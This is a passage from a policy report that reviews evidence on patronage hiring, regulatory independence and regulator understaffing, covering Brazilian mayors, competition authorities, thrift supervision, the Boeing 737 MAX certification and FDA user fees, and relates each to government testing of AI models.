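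Aneja and Xu say the law protected officials from arbitrary dismissal, but Moreira and Pérez stress that it gave nobody tenure, and that federal employees had to wait until 1912 for a rule that managers could remove them only for a just cause. Staff turnover still fell in both services. Moreira and Pérez explain that a politician has less reason to fire a clerk when an examination will decide who replaces him. Consistent with this explanation, the fall in turnover in the customs houses came almost entirely in periods when the presidency had changed parties. This suggests that merit recruitment can provide some of the job security people expect from tenure protection.

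### What politicians do with discretion

Research on Brazil shows how politicians use the kind of control over hiring that the Pendleton Act reduced. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) matches employment records for 1997 to 2014 with a list of about two million political supporters, who had either run for a local council or given money to a campaign. It then looks at mayoral elections won by less than five percentage points. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two candidates' supporters should be alike except in their access to the new mayor.

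About 22.5 percent of the losing side's supporters had a public job in the following four years. Supporters of the winning side were 10.5 percentage points, or 47 percent, more likely to have one. Most Brazilian public jobs formally require an examination. Supporters of the winner were 21 percent more likely to hold one of these jobs and 106 percent more likely to hold a discretionary job, which requires no examination. The 21 percent figure may partly reflect cheating, since journalists have caught officials leaking answers and altering the list of successful candidates. The advantage extended to technical occupations, including doctors, chemists and actuaries.

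The data suggest that mayors traded jobs for support, rather than favoring supporters for more respectable reasons such as shared beliefs or better knowledge of what they could do. People who had recently switched parties gained about as much as loyal members, people who had brought in more votes or money gained more, and supporters of the same party in neighboring towns gained nothing.

Colonnelli and colleagues also point out that the mayor's supporters lost their jobs as soon as the party lost power. They argue that supporters picked for hidden talents would have kept their jobs. But that follows only if new mayors keep a rival's good appointees, and a new mayor who wants jobs for their own supporters has a reason to remove even talented ones.

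More direct evidence comes from Colonnelli and colleagues, who found that the least competent supporters gained the most from their connections. This held for all three of their measures of competence: whether people had the education their job normally requires, their past earnings in the private sector, and how far those earnings exceeded what their background would predict. The pattern may not hold for every kind of supporter, since an earlier study of ordinary party members found no significant evidence of it. Colonnelli and colleagues also measured only who got the jobs, not how well they did them.

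Research on Brazilian schools comes closer to measuring performance. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, also used close elections, comparing towns where a new party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost. New parties brought in new staff across many services and replaced more headmasters and teachers in municipal schools. Pupils' test scores in those schools were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil in the middle of a ranking of 100 down two or three places. There was no effect in local schools that the town did not run, so general upheaval in the town is an unlikely explanation. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor differences.

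This fits the postal evidence that losing experienced staff does harm, but it doesn't test merit recruitment, because the departing teachers may also have been patronage hires. Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that outgoing governments cause disruption too, by reshuffling staff between losing an election and leaving office.

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007), the best-known comparison of senior managers, used the 0-to-100 scores that the George W. Bush administration gave its own programs for planning, management and results. According to a summary by Good Authority, a political science site, the study covered more than 600 programs and 242 managers, about three-quarters of them political appointees. The appointees were better educated on average, but programs run by career civil servants scored significantly higher.

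That is only a correlation. A president may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble, and some appointees may want a program to fail. Lewis discusses both problems in an appendix. *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) describes a follow-up by Gallo and Lewis that covered 1,016 programs and separated the appointees into two groups. Programs under people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those under other appointees or career executives. This suggests that the lower scores have more to do with appointing people as a reward than with political appointment in general.

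### When discretion chooses well

Toral (2023) argues in *How Patronage Delivers* that ties between officials and politicians can make officials more accountable and more effective, contrary to the usual view that political appointments simply damage government. The evidence comes from natural experiments, surveys and interviews in Brazilian towns. As a hypothetical example, a headmaster who knows the mayor might get a leaking roof repaired sooner, and the mayor could insist on results if he had the power to dismiss the headmaster.

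Toral found that patronage had harmful effects as well as helpful ones. The argument is compatible with the findings of Colonnelli and colleagues, because patronage could select weaker people and still give them better access to money and attention. But that access lasts only as long as the politician stays in office, and an agency that has to report bad news about a minister's favored policy might do better without it.

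The Royal Navy is a more direct challenge to merit rules, because officers with family ties outperformed those without. Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, found this in the battle records of more than 5,800 officers promoted between 1690 and 1849, when admirals had wide discretion over promotions. The admirals differed a good deal from one another, though, and Voth and Xu conclude that discretion allowed both "good" and "bad" patronage.

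Their explanation is private information. People with inside knowledge of their relatives can use it to pick out the capable ones or to protect the incompetent ones. Officers with family ties may also have been more skilled. In a later working paper, *Legacy on Deck*, Voth and Xu found that the sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers, and took this as evidence that fathers passed on their skills. If so, connected officers might have done better even under admirals who had no private information about them.

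Admirals and Brazilian mayors both had discretion, so the difference must lie in how they used it. Discretion can beat an examination only if the person choosing knows something relevant about the candidates that an examination would not reveal. This is most likely when the chooser has done the same work and the skill is hard to test on paper. An examination is probably the better choice when the job calls for ordinary, easily tested skills, such as bookkeeping in a customs house.

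An official who knows which candidate is best may still prefer a loyal one. An admiral fighting a war is hurt by a bad captain, whereas a mayor may lose little by hiring a bad clerk who brought in votes. Audits can change these incentives. *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection* (León and Santos, 2024) found that randomly assigned audits of Brazilian towns led to better public employees, partly because politicians put more effort into recruitment and relied less on patronage. Such audits work only if an outsider can tell good work from bad, which is much easier with captured ships or missing money than with advice.

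### Which of these jobs resemble AI testing?

The customs appraiser is probably the closest match to a government official overseeing AI. Importers presented the goods and the invoice, and stood to gain money if the appraiser undervalued the goods. Appraisers needed to know prices in the exporting country, and officers had to test raw sugar chemically to set its duty. One sugar importer tampered with the scales. An AI company likewise supplies both the model and much of the information about it, and has a commercial interest in a favorable result.

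Moreira and Pérez could measure only money, not how often appraisers caught a false declaration, so their result is weak evidence on whether merit recruitment would help AI testers find what a company has missed. The problem with exempt positions is more relevant, because a government that requires merit recruitment for an institute's permanent engineers but not for its director, advisers or temporary staff invites the same evasion.

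Sorting mail has much less in common with testing AI models. Postal clerks handled thousands of similar items, and a railway clerk would soon notice a mistake, whereas AI testers examine a few unusual models and nobody may ever learn what they missed. Losing experienced people probably harms AI testing too, and the harm could be greater where the work takes longer to learn, but neither the postal study nor the schools study shows how much greater. The program managers Lewis studied are more like the director of an AI institute than its testers.

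Naval officers did very different work from AI testers, but a senior researcher who hires testers after seeing their past work is in a position somewhat like an admiral's, with knowledge that a general civil service examination would not provide. A minister who hires them is usually closer to the mayor's position. But admirals could learn fairly quickly from battles which captains were good, while even an institute whose researchers do the hiring may go years without finding out which of its testers miss problems.

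## Do regulators shielded from politicians do better work?

An agency can hire excellent people and still decide badly if ministers overrule them. Since the 1970s, many governments have moved regulation out of ministries and into agencies whose heads politicians cannot easily direct. This takes power away from elected officials, and supporters usually justify it by arguing that independent agencies do better work. Koop and Hanretty (2018) note in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* that hardly anyone had tested that claim.

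### Two arguments for independence

One argument for independence is that it helps an agency draw on expertise. Officials usually know more than politicians about their subject, whether they work in a ministry or an independent agency. The usual explanation for what independence adds is that politicians who keep control of an agency also set its procedures, which can keep knowledge out. Officials may have to consult generalist managers and political leaders, or face limits on using consultants and hiring specialists for short periods. Such limits would restrict an AI institute that needed a biologist for six months.

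The other argument is that independent regulators make a government's commitments more believable. Suppose a government promises energy companies that it will let them charge enough to recover the cost of new power stations. Before an election, it will be tempted to cap prices instead. Investors who expect this may not fund the stations, even if the government would have kept its promise. They have less reason to worry if an agency with an unelected head decides what the companies can charge.

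The same reasoning applies to banks. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, explain that governments can win votes by supervising banks loosely and letting credit grow, but this causes financial instability later. A government that wants AI companies to expand at home could be similarly tempted to regulate them loosely.

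The commitment argument matters most for a body that can make binding decisions, like the EU AI Office. For an advisory body like UK AISI, the promise worth protecting is only that ministers will not suppress or soften its findings.

### Competition authorities in 30 countries

Koop and Hanretty tested whether independence is linked to the quality of work at competition authorities, which investigate cartels and companies that abuse their market power. They studied authorities in 30 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 2005 to 2014, leaving out those inside a ministry. When a reform changed an authority's design, they counted it as a new body, which gave them 46 in total.

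As in their earlier work, they measured formal independence by asking questions about each authority's statute, eighteen in this case. Their method treats each answer as a sign of an underlying trait and, rather than simply adding up the answers, gives more weight to questions that separate high scorers from low ones. The length of board members' terms received a lot of weight, and formal control of the budget almost none. The scores ran from −3.52 for Poland's authority after 2007 to 2.17 for Mexico's after 2013.

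A second scale measured formal accountability to politicians. Its eleven questions cover duties such as sending plans, budgets and reports to the government or parliament, and whether parliament can hold a hearing with the head of the authority.

The measure of quality is the star rating, from one to five, that the trade publication *Global Competition Review* gives each authority every year. The publication surveys people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists. Its staff then add their own judgment after conducting interviews and reviewing budgets and caseloads. The ratings assess how well an authority works, not how competitive the country's markets are, which depends on many other things.

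Four stars may not exceed three by as much as three exceed two, so Koop and Hanretty used an ordered probit model. It assumes that each authority has an underlying quality that nobody observes directly:

underlying quality = (0.76 × independence) − (0.70 × accountability) + (0.84 × log of staff) + other measured features + a term for the country + chance

Each time underlying quality passes a threshold, the rating goes up by half a star. These are the estimates from the version of the model that Koop and Hanretty prefer:

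| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Formal accountability to politicians | −0.70 | 0.34 |
| Number of competition staff (log) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Legal powers | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Effectiveness of the country's government | 2.03 | 0.47 |
| EU membership | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Share of staff working on competition | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Years of experience (log) | −0.08 | 0.32 |

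An authority that was average on every measure had a 20 percent chance of earning four stars or more. Under the model's assumptions about random variation, its underlying quality was 0.84 below the four-star threshold. One more unit of independence raises that quality by 0.76, which increases the chance to about 47 percent. In Koop and Hanretty's own example, moving the average authority into the top fifth for independence raises the chance to just over 40 percent.

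In the same illustration, adding 100 staff had a smaller effect than more independence. But the model uses the logarithm of staff numbers, so the effect depends on how many people an authority already has. In the model, doubling the staff raises underlying quality by 0.58, enough to raise the chance of four stars from 20 to 40 percent. Half of the observations had fewer than 100 competition staff, and 100 more people would at least double the staff of those authorities. So it isn't clear that a small body would gain more from a statute giving it more independence than from more people. The staffing result is also somewhat fragile, since it disappeared when Koop and Hanretty measured staff relative to the size of the economy.

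The quality of the wider bureaucracy seems to matter a great deal. The World Bank's government effectiveness index measures perceptions of a country's public services and civil service. A half-point increase on this index is associated with a larger improvement in regulators' work than a full-unit increase in independence. Koop and Hanretty suggest that an authority inherits a basic level of capacity from the civil service around it. The index also reflects how free people think the civil service is from political pressure, so it may capture part of the effect of independence.

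Some authorities did well without much formal independence. Germany's Federal Cartel Office rose from four stars to five with a formal independence score of −1.44, one of the lowest in the data. Mexico's authority had the highest score but only three stars. Formal independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high rating, although it may still help on average. German ministers may choose to leave the office alone despite its low formal independence. Hanretty and Koop had earlier described a chain from formal independence to actual independence, then to decisions and finally to outcomes, but an authority can have actual independence without much formal independence.

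It is less certain whether independence causes the higher ratings. The model's country term accounts for lasting national differences only if they are unrelated to independence and the other features, which is doubtful. After the few reforms within countries, ratings moved in different directions. Greece's authority gained independence in 2012, and its rating rose from 2.5 stars to between 3 and 3.5, though it had already been rising. The Dutch authority gained some independence in 2013, and its rating fell from 4 to 3.5.

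### What expert ratings can miss

*Global Competition Review* gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, such as those against former state-owned companies, so an authority earns stars partly for acting independently. Some of the correlation may therefore mean only that authorities with strong legal protections stand up to governments more often, not that they do better analysis.

In the one year for which Koop and Hanretty give a figure, only about one in seven of the experts the publication identified answered its survey. Koop and Hanretty also could not check how much the experts agreed. Ratings in neighboring years had a correlation of 0.96, which could mean that the ratings are reliable or that reputations change slowly. The ratings' correlation with business executives' views of anti-monopoly policy was much lower, at 0.38.

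The ratings also don't reflect cartels that an authority never noticed. A lawyer who has dealt with an authority can judge whether its officials asked good questions, but can't know what they missed at other companies. Ratings of AI testers by the companies they test would have the same gap.

### Bad loans

Research on banking avoids some of these problems by measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the supervisor. Fraccaroli and colleagues studied non-performing loans, which borrowers are failing to repay, at more than 3,000 banks in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019. After reforms that made supervisors more independent, banks had a smaller share of these loans and took less risk. They also lent less, which fits the idea that independent supervisors are stricter, but were no less profitable.

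*Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) reports on a larger version with 98 countries. The index covers the appointment and removal of the supervisor's head, separation from government, freedom to set technical rules, and politicians' role in approving the budget. A score one unit higher was associated with a share of bad loans 0.4 percentage points lower. An established index of central bank independence showed no such relationship, so freedom in the supervisory work itself seems to be what matters.

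Reverse causation is less likely to explain a result based on data from individual banks, since trouble at one bank rarely prompts a national reform. But a government that makes its supervisor independent may tighten other rules at the same time, and a supervisor that wants to report few bad loans may get banks to hide them rather than avoid them. Sowerbutts also works for the Bank of England, an independent supervisor with an obvious interest in the result.

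Greater independence seemed to limit the rise in bad loans during banking crises, but this finding was less robust. Crises are so rare that Sowerbutts and colleagues could not test whether independence prevents them. Researchers studying AI oversight would face the same difficulty with the disasters that matter most, because those are also the rarest.

### Why would officials become experts?

Neither study shows that independence made officials more expert. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of when officials would have an incentive to gain expertise. It does not provide evidence of how officials behave.

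In the model, a legislature employs an official who may stay for one period or two. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about material rewards. Learning the job takes effort, and much of the knowledge, such as the details of an agency's records, is worth little elsewhere. Private employers pay more. The legislature cannot pay extra for expertise, but it can give officials discretion, meaning room to choose the policy themselves. A zealot becomes an expert only if

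gain now + p × (gain from staying − pay given up) > cost of learning

Here p is the chance that an official who wants to stay can do so, so it measures tenure protection. "Gain now" is how much learning the job improves policy in the first period, as judged by the zealot. "Gain from staying" is how much better policy is in the second period than it would be under a newcomer. Gailmard and Patty assume that the gain now is never enough by itself to make learning the job worthwhile.

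Suppose the gain now is 3, the gain from staying is 8, the pay given up is 4 and the burden of learning is 5. With complete job security, the expected benefit of learning is 3 + (8 − 4) = 7, which is more than 5, so the zealot learns. If the chance of keeping the job is only 0.25, the benefit falls to 3 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 4, and the zealot doesn't learn. If the legislature allows so little discretion that the gain from staying falls to 4, the benefit is 3 however safe the job is. Slackers gain nothing from better policy, so they never learn, and they leave for better pay.

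In the model, then, it takes both tenure protection and discretion to produce experts, and even with both, a large enough pay gap prevents it. If the zealot in the example had to give up 7 instead of 4, the left side could never exceed 4.

The legislature must also want experts. It gives no discretion to officials who have learned nothing, because they know no more than it does. If its aims differ too much from the officials', or there is little uncertainty for expertise to resolve, the legislature does better to give narrow instructions and accept high turnover.

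As a result, the experts who stay are those with strong views, and they are free to act on them. Gailmard and Patty call this "politicized competence" and conclude that neutral experts are not available unless officials happen to share the legislature's goals. An AI institute that retained staff this way would keep those who care most about AI policy, and their judgments might reflect their own policy views.

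The model only partly fits AI testing, because it assumes that expertise is at least partly tied to the job. Koop and Hanretty doubt that this is as true of regulators, since the companies they regulate also want their skills. Using a later model, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that agencies need quite different personnel policies depending on whether private employers value the expertise. Engineers have good reason to learn AI testing whether or not a government offers them tenure, and the harder problem is keeping them. The original model applies better to knowledge of secret threat assessments or an institute's own past tests, which is worth less to other employers.

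### Freedom inside the civil service

Officials' discretion also depends on their managers. Rasul and Rogger (2016), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, found that organizations in Nigeria's federal civil service that gave mid-level officials more autonomy completed more of their public projects.

Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017) tried to replicate this in Ghana, using different measures of management and results, and again found that autonomy was associated with more effective organizations. Their *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (2018) combines progress reports on 3,600 projects with a survey of management in the ministries responsible. More use of incentives and monitoring was associated with fewer completed projects.

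These are correlations, and managers may watch officials more closely when projects are already failing. The autonomy is also freedom from superiors within a ministry, which a minister could grant without changing the law. Verifying that a project was finished is much easier than verifying that an AI model was tested thoroughly.

### Should experts answer to elected leaders?

Regulators make decisions that affect everyone, and voters cannot remove them. According to Carrigan and Poole (2015), independence encourages deeper expertise and more durable decisions, but it can also weaken public accountability and leave a regulator open to capture by the industry it oversees.

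The US Supreme Court sided with democratic control in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) by letting the president dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that officials answer to the president, and through the president to the people, only if the president can remove them. Justice Gorsuch added that the idea of neutral technical experts running such agencies now looked "quaint". Gailmard and Patty also doubt that experts are neutral, but in their model a legislature may still be better off with opinionated experts than with none. The Federal Trade Commission was one of only three authorities in Koop and Hanretty's data to reach five stars, and it scored high for formal independence.

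A common reply to the democratic objection is that independence and accountability apply at different times. Koop and Hanretty define accountability as a duty to report and explain one's conduct. A regulator can therefore make a decision without interference and later defend it before parliament.

Their data support the reply in one respect. The correlation between formal independence and formal accountability was −0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero, so governments do not have to give up one to get the other. Spain's authority, for example, scored high on both after 2013 and had four stars.

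Accountability did not improve the work, although Koop and Hanretty had also expected it to, partly because psychologists have found that people handle information more carefully when they may have to justify themselves. Moving the average authority into the top fifth for accountability lowered its chance of four stars from 20 to 11.6 percent, though this effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. There was also no clear evidence that independence works better when accountability is high. Koop and Hanretty found no sign that governments had imposed more duties on authorities because of poor ratings. They suggest instead that reporting takes up time, or that officials who must report to politicians start to anticipate what the politicians want.

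The accountability scale tests the reply only imperfectly, however. An authority scores highest if the government or parliament must approve its plans and budgets, which gives politicians a say in advance, whereas the reply concerns explanations afterward. The duties on the scale are also mostly routine paperwork. Koop and Hanretty did not measure the effect of having to explain a particular decision in public, which might be different. They think accountability is worth having for democratic legitimacy even if it lowers quality somewhat.

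A duty to explain still leaves the decision with the regulator, even when the minister disagrees. How much this matters depends on the decision. Whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon is a question of fact, and voters gain nothing if a minister can change the answer. But voters' views should count in deciding how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits. The democratic objection is therefore weak against an institute that only tests models and reports the results, and much stronger against a regulator that can take a model off the market.

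## What happens when a regulator lacks technical staff?

A regulator that is free of political interference may still be unable to do its work because it has too few staff, because its staff have too little experience, or because its experienced staff never see the information that matters most. These problems often occur together, since an agency that loses staff usually loses experience too, and overstretched engineers ask companies for fewer documents. But they need different remedies, since hiring more engineers does little for an agency that never receives the key safety analysis.

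Three American cases show at least some of the effects of having more or fewer staff. A savings-bank supervisor lost most of its people within months, an aviation regulator let a manufacturer approve much of its own aircraft, and a drug regulator gained reviewers when companies began to pay for them.

### Savings banks without supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised most American savings banks, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The bank for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, was in Little Rock. Texas had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress resisted until their influence weakened. In 1983 the national board approved the move, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach, and the bank relocated within a few months.

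Most of the supervisors resigned rather than relocate. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treat this as a natural experiment. According to their 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division left, including the chief. Nearly all of the remaining eleven were clerical staff or junior assistants. Two field agents split a territory of 550,000 square miles with almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

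The district also had examiners, who worked for the national board and did not leave in such numbers. They checked the books for technical violations, but had no authority to judge what a thrift's assets were worth or to ask for corrections. The supervisors did the work that required judgment, such as assessing the quality of loans and managers and getting boards of directors to fix problems. The number of examinations per thrift also fell by 28 percent, and most of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days.

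The supervisors' departure had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, and the rules stayed the same. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district with those in the rest of the country, before and after the move. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could do business the thrifts themselves could not. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had recently opened these markets to thrifts, and few managers knew the markets well.

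| Outcome | Thrifts in the ninth district, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher on average, over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Grew 15 to 21 percent more |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | 0.2 to 0.4 points higher |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | About 1 point lower |

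Capital absorbs a bank's losses. The unsupervised thrifts reported slightly more of it than the others, but they were counting more items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Someone who read only their reported capital ratios would have concluded that they had become safer.

The evidence that the loss of supervisors caused the extra risk-taking is unusually good. The obvious rival explanation is falling oil prices, which hurt Texas and Louisiana in these years. But the results were nearly identical without Texas, and thrifts in Arkansas took on more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, although neither state depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, even when Kandrac and Schlusche looked only at the banks most similar to the thrifts.

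The estimate of how many additional thrifts failed is rougher. Kandrac and Schlusche calculate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30 percent, which takes the probability from 26 percent, the rate outside the district, to 31 percent. They attribute roughly 24 failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. But a 5-point increase produces 24 failures only across almost 500 thrifts, so they seem to have applied it to every thrift in the district, including the state-chartered ones that they left out of the main comparison.

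In early 1986 the head of the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, largely because of what the visitors had found. The growth in extra risk stopped even though the visitors knew nothing about the individual thrifts, so local knowledge was apparently not essential to stopping it. But the visitors did know how to supervise a thrift, and much of the risky lending had already happened. Kandrac and Schlusche suggest that the visitors might have achieved more with local knowledge, and that the district's new recruits may have reduced the extra risk later as they gained that knowledge.

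One district's experience might be exceptional, but *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, supports the same conclusion. It finds that when large banks get more supervisory attention because of their size rank in their region, their loans are less risky than those of similar banks, and they don't grow more slowly or earn less.

The ninth district took more than two years to recover, although the country had plenty of people who could do the job. An AI regulator that lost its testers for two years would miss several generations of models. It could also borrow replacements from far fewer places, mainly other governments' institutes, outside evaluators and the companies themselves. The thrift supervisors also left just as thrifts were entering unfamiliar markets, where past accounts were a poor guide to new risks. AI regulators face that situation much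 of the time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has relied for more than 50 years on manufacturers' employees to do some of its work. Most other countries' aviation authorities do something similar. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 employees authorized to act for the FAA, and Boeing chose, paid and supervised them.

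After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined the plane's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programs, and some of these staff were new to the work.

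The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA was supposed to delegate low-risk and well-understood work and keep anything new or critical to safety. It at first kept the safety documents for the flight-control software that later played a central part in both crashes, but then delegated those too.

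The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on one of two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

#### What the FAA's engineers knew

Some people at the FAA had heard of MCAS, but they were in separate groups that each had only part of the information. Boeing had designed the software mainly for high-speed maneuvers and extended it to low speeds during flight testing, but some of the certification documents still described the earlier version. Other details were scattered among revisions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of what would happen if the software failed, too late to influence the design. The full analysis, with its main assumptions,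 stayed in Boeing's internal files.

The technical review's members believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, the agency would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the software could overpower the pilots' controls.

Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, record employees' concern that emphasizing MCAS as a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and had called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had given the FAA such information, but found that it had withheld the result of a simulator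 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the outcome "catastrophic".

Ten seconds mattered because Boeing had assumed a pilot would need only four, one to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. In ten seconds it could move more than twice as far.

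The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and traced the three-second figure to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The FAA also had very few certification staff who specialized in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. One of them might have questioned the four-second assumption even without knowing about Boeing's test. The lack of this expertise may therefore have contributed, along with Boeing's secrecy and the low number of engineers.

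#### How much was due to staffing?

The technical review concluded that a shortage of resources "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists being involved, and that some of the engineers had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft. The House committee's staff stated more firmly that understaffing led the FAA to delegate so much, but they relied heavily on the technical review's evidence. Neither report compares the 737 MAX with a similar project that had more FAA engineers, so it is unclear how many would have been enough.

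The committee's staff also blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of openness, and the FAA for "regulatory capture", meaning that it had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. They describe two cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, one over the 737 MAX's rudder cable and the other over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. More experts would not have helped if managers were going to overrule them. In a later survey, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

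Members of the technical review thought the FAA could safely delegate even extensive testing to manufacturers if it stayed closely involved. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating a great deal of work. The problem with the 737 MAX was that the FAA no longer knew enough to decide which work to keep. Boeing's procedures made this worse by requiring employees who acted for the FAA to try to settle problems inside the company before contacting the agency's engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure".

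The many provisions for self-assessment in Schwab and colleagues' data suggest that AI companies already do much of the testing of their own models. Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had received its first descriptions of the system, and an AI company can likewise keep training a model, or give it new tools, after government testers have seen it. Extra testers will not notice the change if nobody tells them about it. But a duty to report every change would help only if the regulator had staff who could pick out the few that matter from hundreds of pages of documents.

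### Drug companies pay for reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. By the early 1990s approvals were slow, partly because the agency lacked staff. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviews and hire more reviewers with the money. The listed fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, according to Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*

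The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. Critics suspected that the FDA was being lenient with the companies that now paid for its reviewers.

Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues (2003) tested this with 843 applications from 1977 to 2000. They found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and that the amount of staff funding seemed to matter much more than its source. The early years are especially useful because the FDA's staffing was changing before any company paid a fee. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), Carpenter says that the effect of extra staff was visible several years before PDUFA, and that a search for the act's other effects on approval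 times found little. The researchers estimated that approvals would still have taken about 24 months if the FDA had kept its staff at the 1980 level.

This is good evidence that a shortage of reviewers had caused much of the delay. But the figure of 3.3 months cannot hold for every increase in staff, because 600 more staff would then have cut almost 20 months from an average that was already down to 19. The causes are also harder to separate after 1992, when fees, new staff and deadlines arrived together.

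Experience with a company also seems to speed up reviews. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs and concluded that large firms had an advantage mainly because the FDA knew them from earlier applications and favored the first drugs for a disease. They also tested other explanations, including political influence. Testers who have already examined three of a company's AI models will likewise probably work faster on the fourth, and an institute with high turnover would keep losing that advantage.

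#### Did speed cost safety?

A faster review is not necessarily a better one. In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. These targets were not legally binding, but Congress considered the FDA's performance when renewing its authority to collect the fees, which then paid for about half of its $680 million budget for drug reviews.

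A 2008 study led by Carpenter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found more safety problems among drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline. Companies later withdrew these drugs 5.5 times as often as others, and the drugs were 4.4 times as likely to receive the FDA's most serious warning, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). Withdrawals are rare, so the first ratio probably depends on a small number of drugs. Difficult applications may also be more likely to run up to the deadline, and the drugs involved may be riskier however long the review takes. Still, one would expect this pattern if reviewers under time pressure left some questions unanswered.

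A 2014 study by Frank and colleagues, cited in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, found more serious warnings and withdrawals in the era of faster approval. This broader comparison is less informative because much else changed over the same period. The newsletter itself attributes the increase to industry money and to the laws, rules and attitudes that came with it.

The studies suggest that the source of a regulator's money may matter less than the conditions attached to it. The FDA used company fees to hire reviewers, who made it faster. The deadlines that came with the fees are more likely to have caused harm, and Congress could have attached the same deadlines to tax money. But a regulator that needs its fees renewed has a strong reason to satisfy the companies that pay them. If developers of frontier models paid similar fees, the money would come from a handful of very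 large companies, each with more influence over the regulator's budget than most drug firms have over the FDA's.

#### The cuts of 2025

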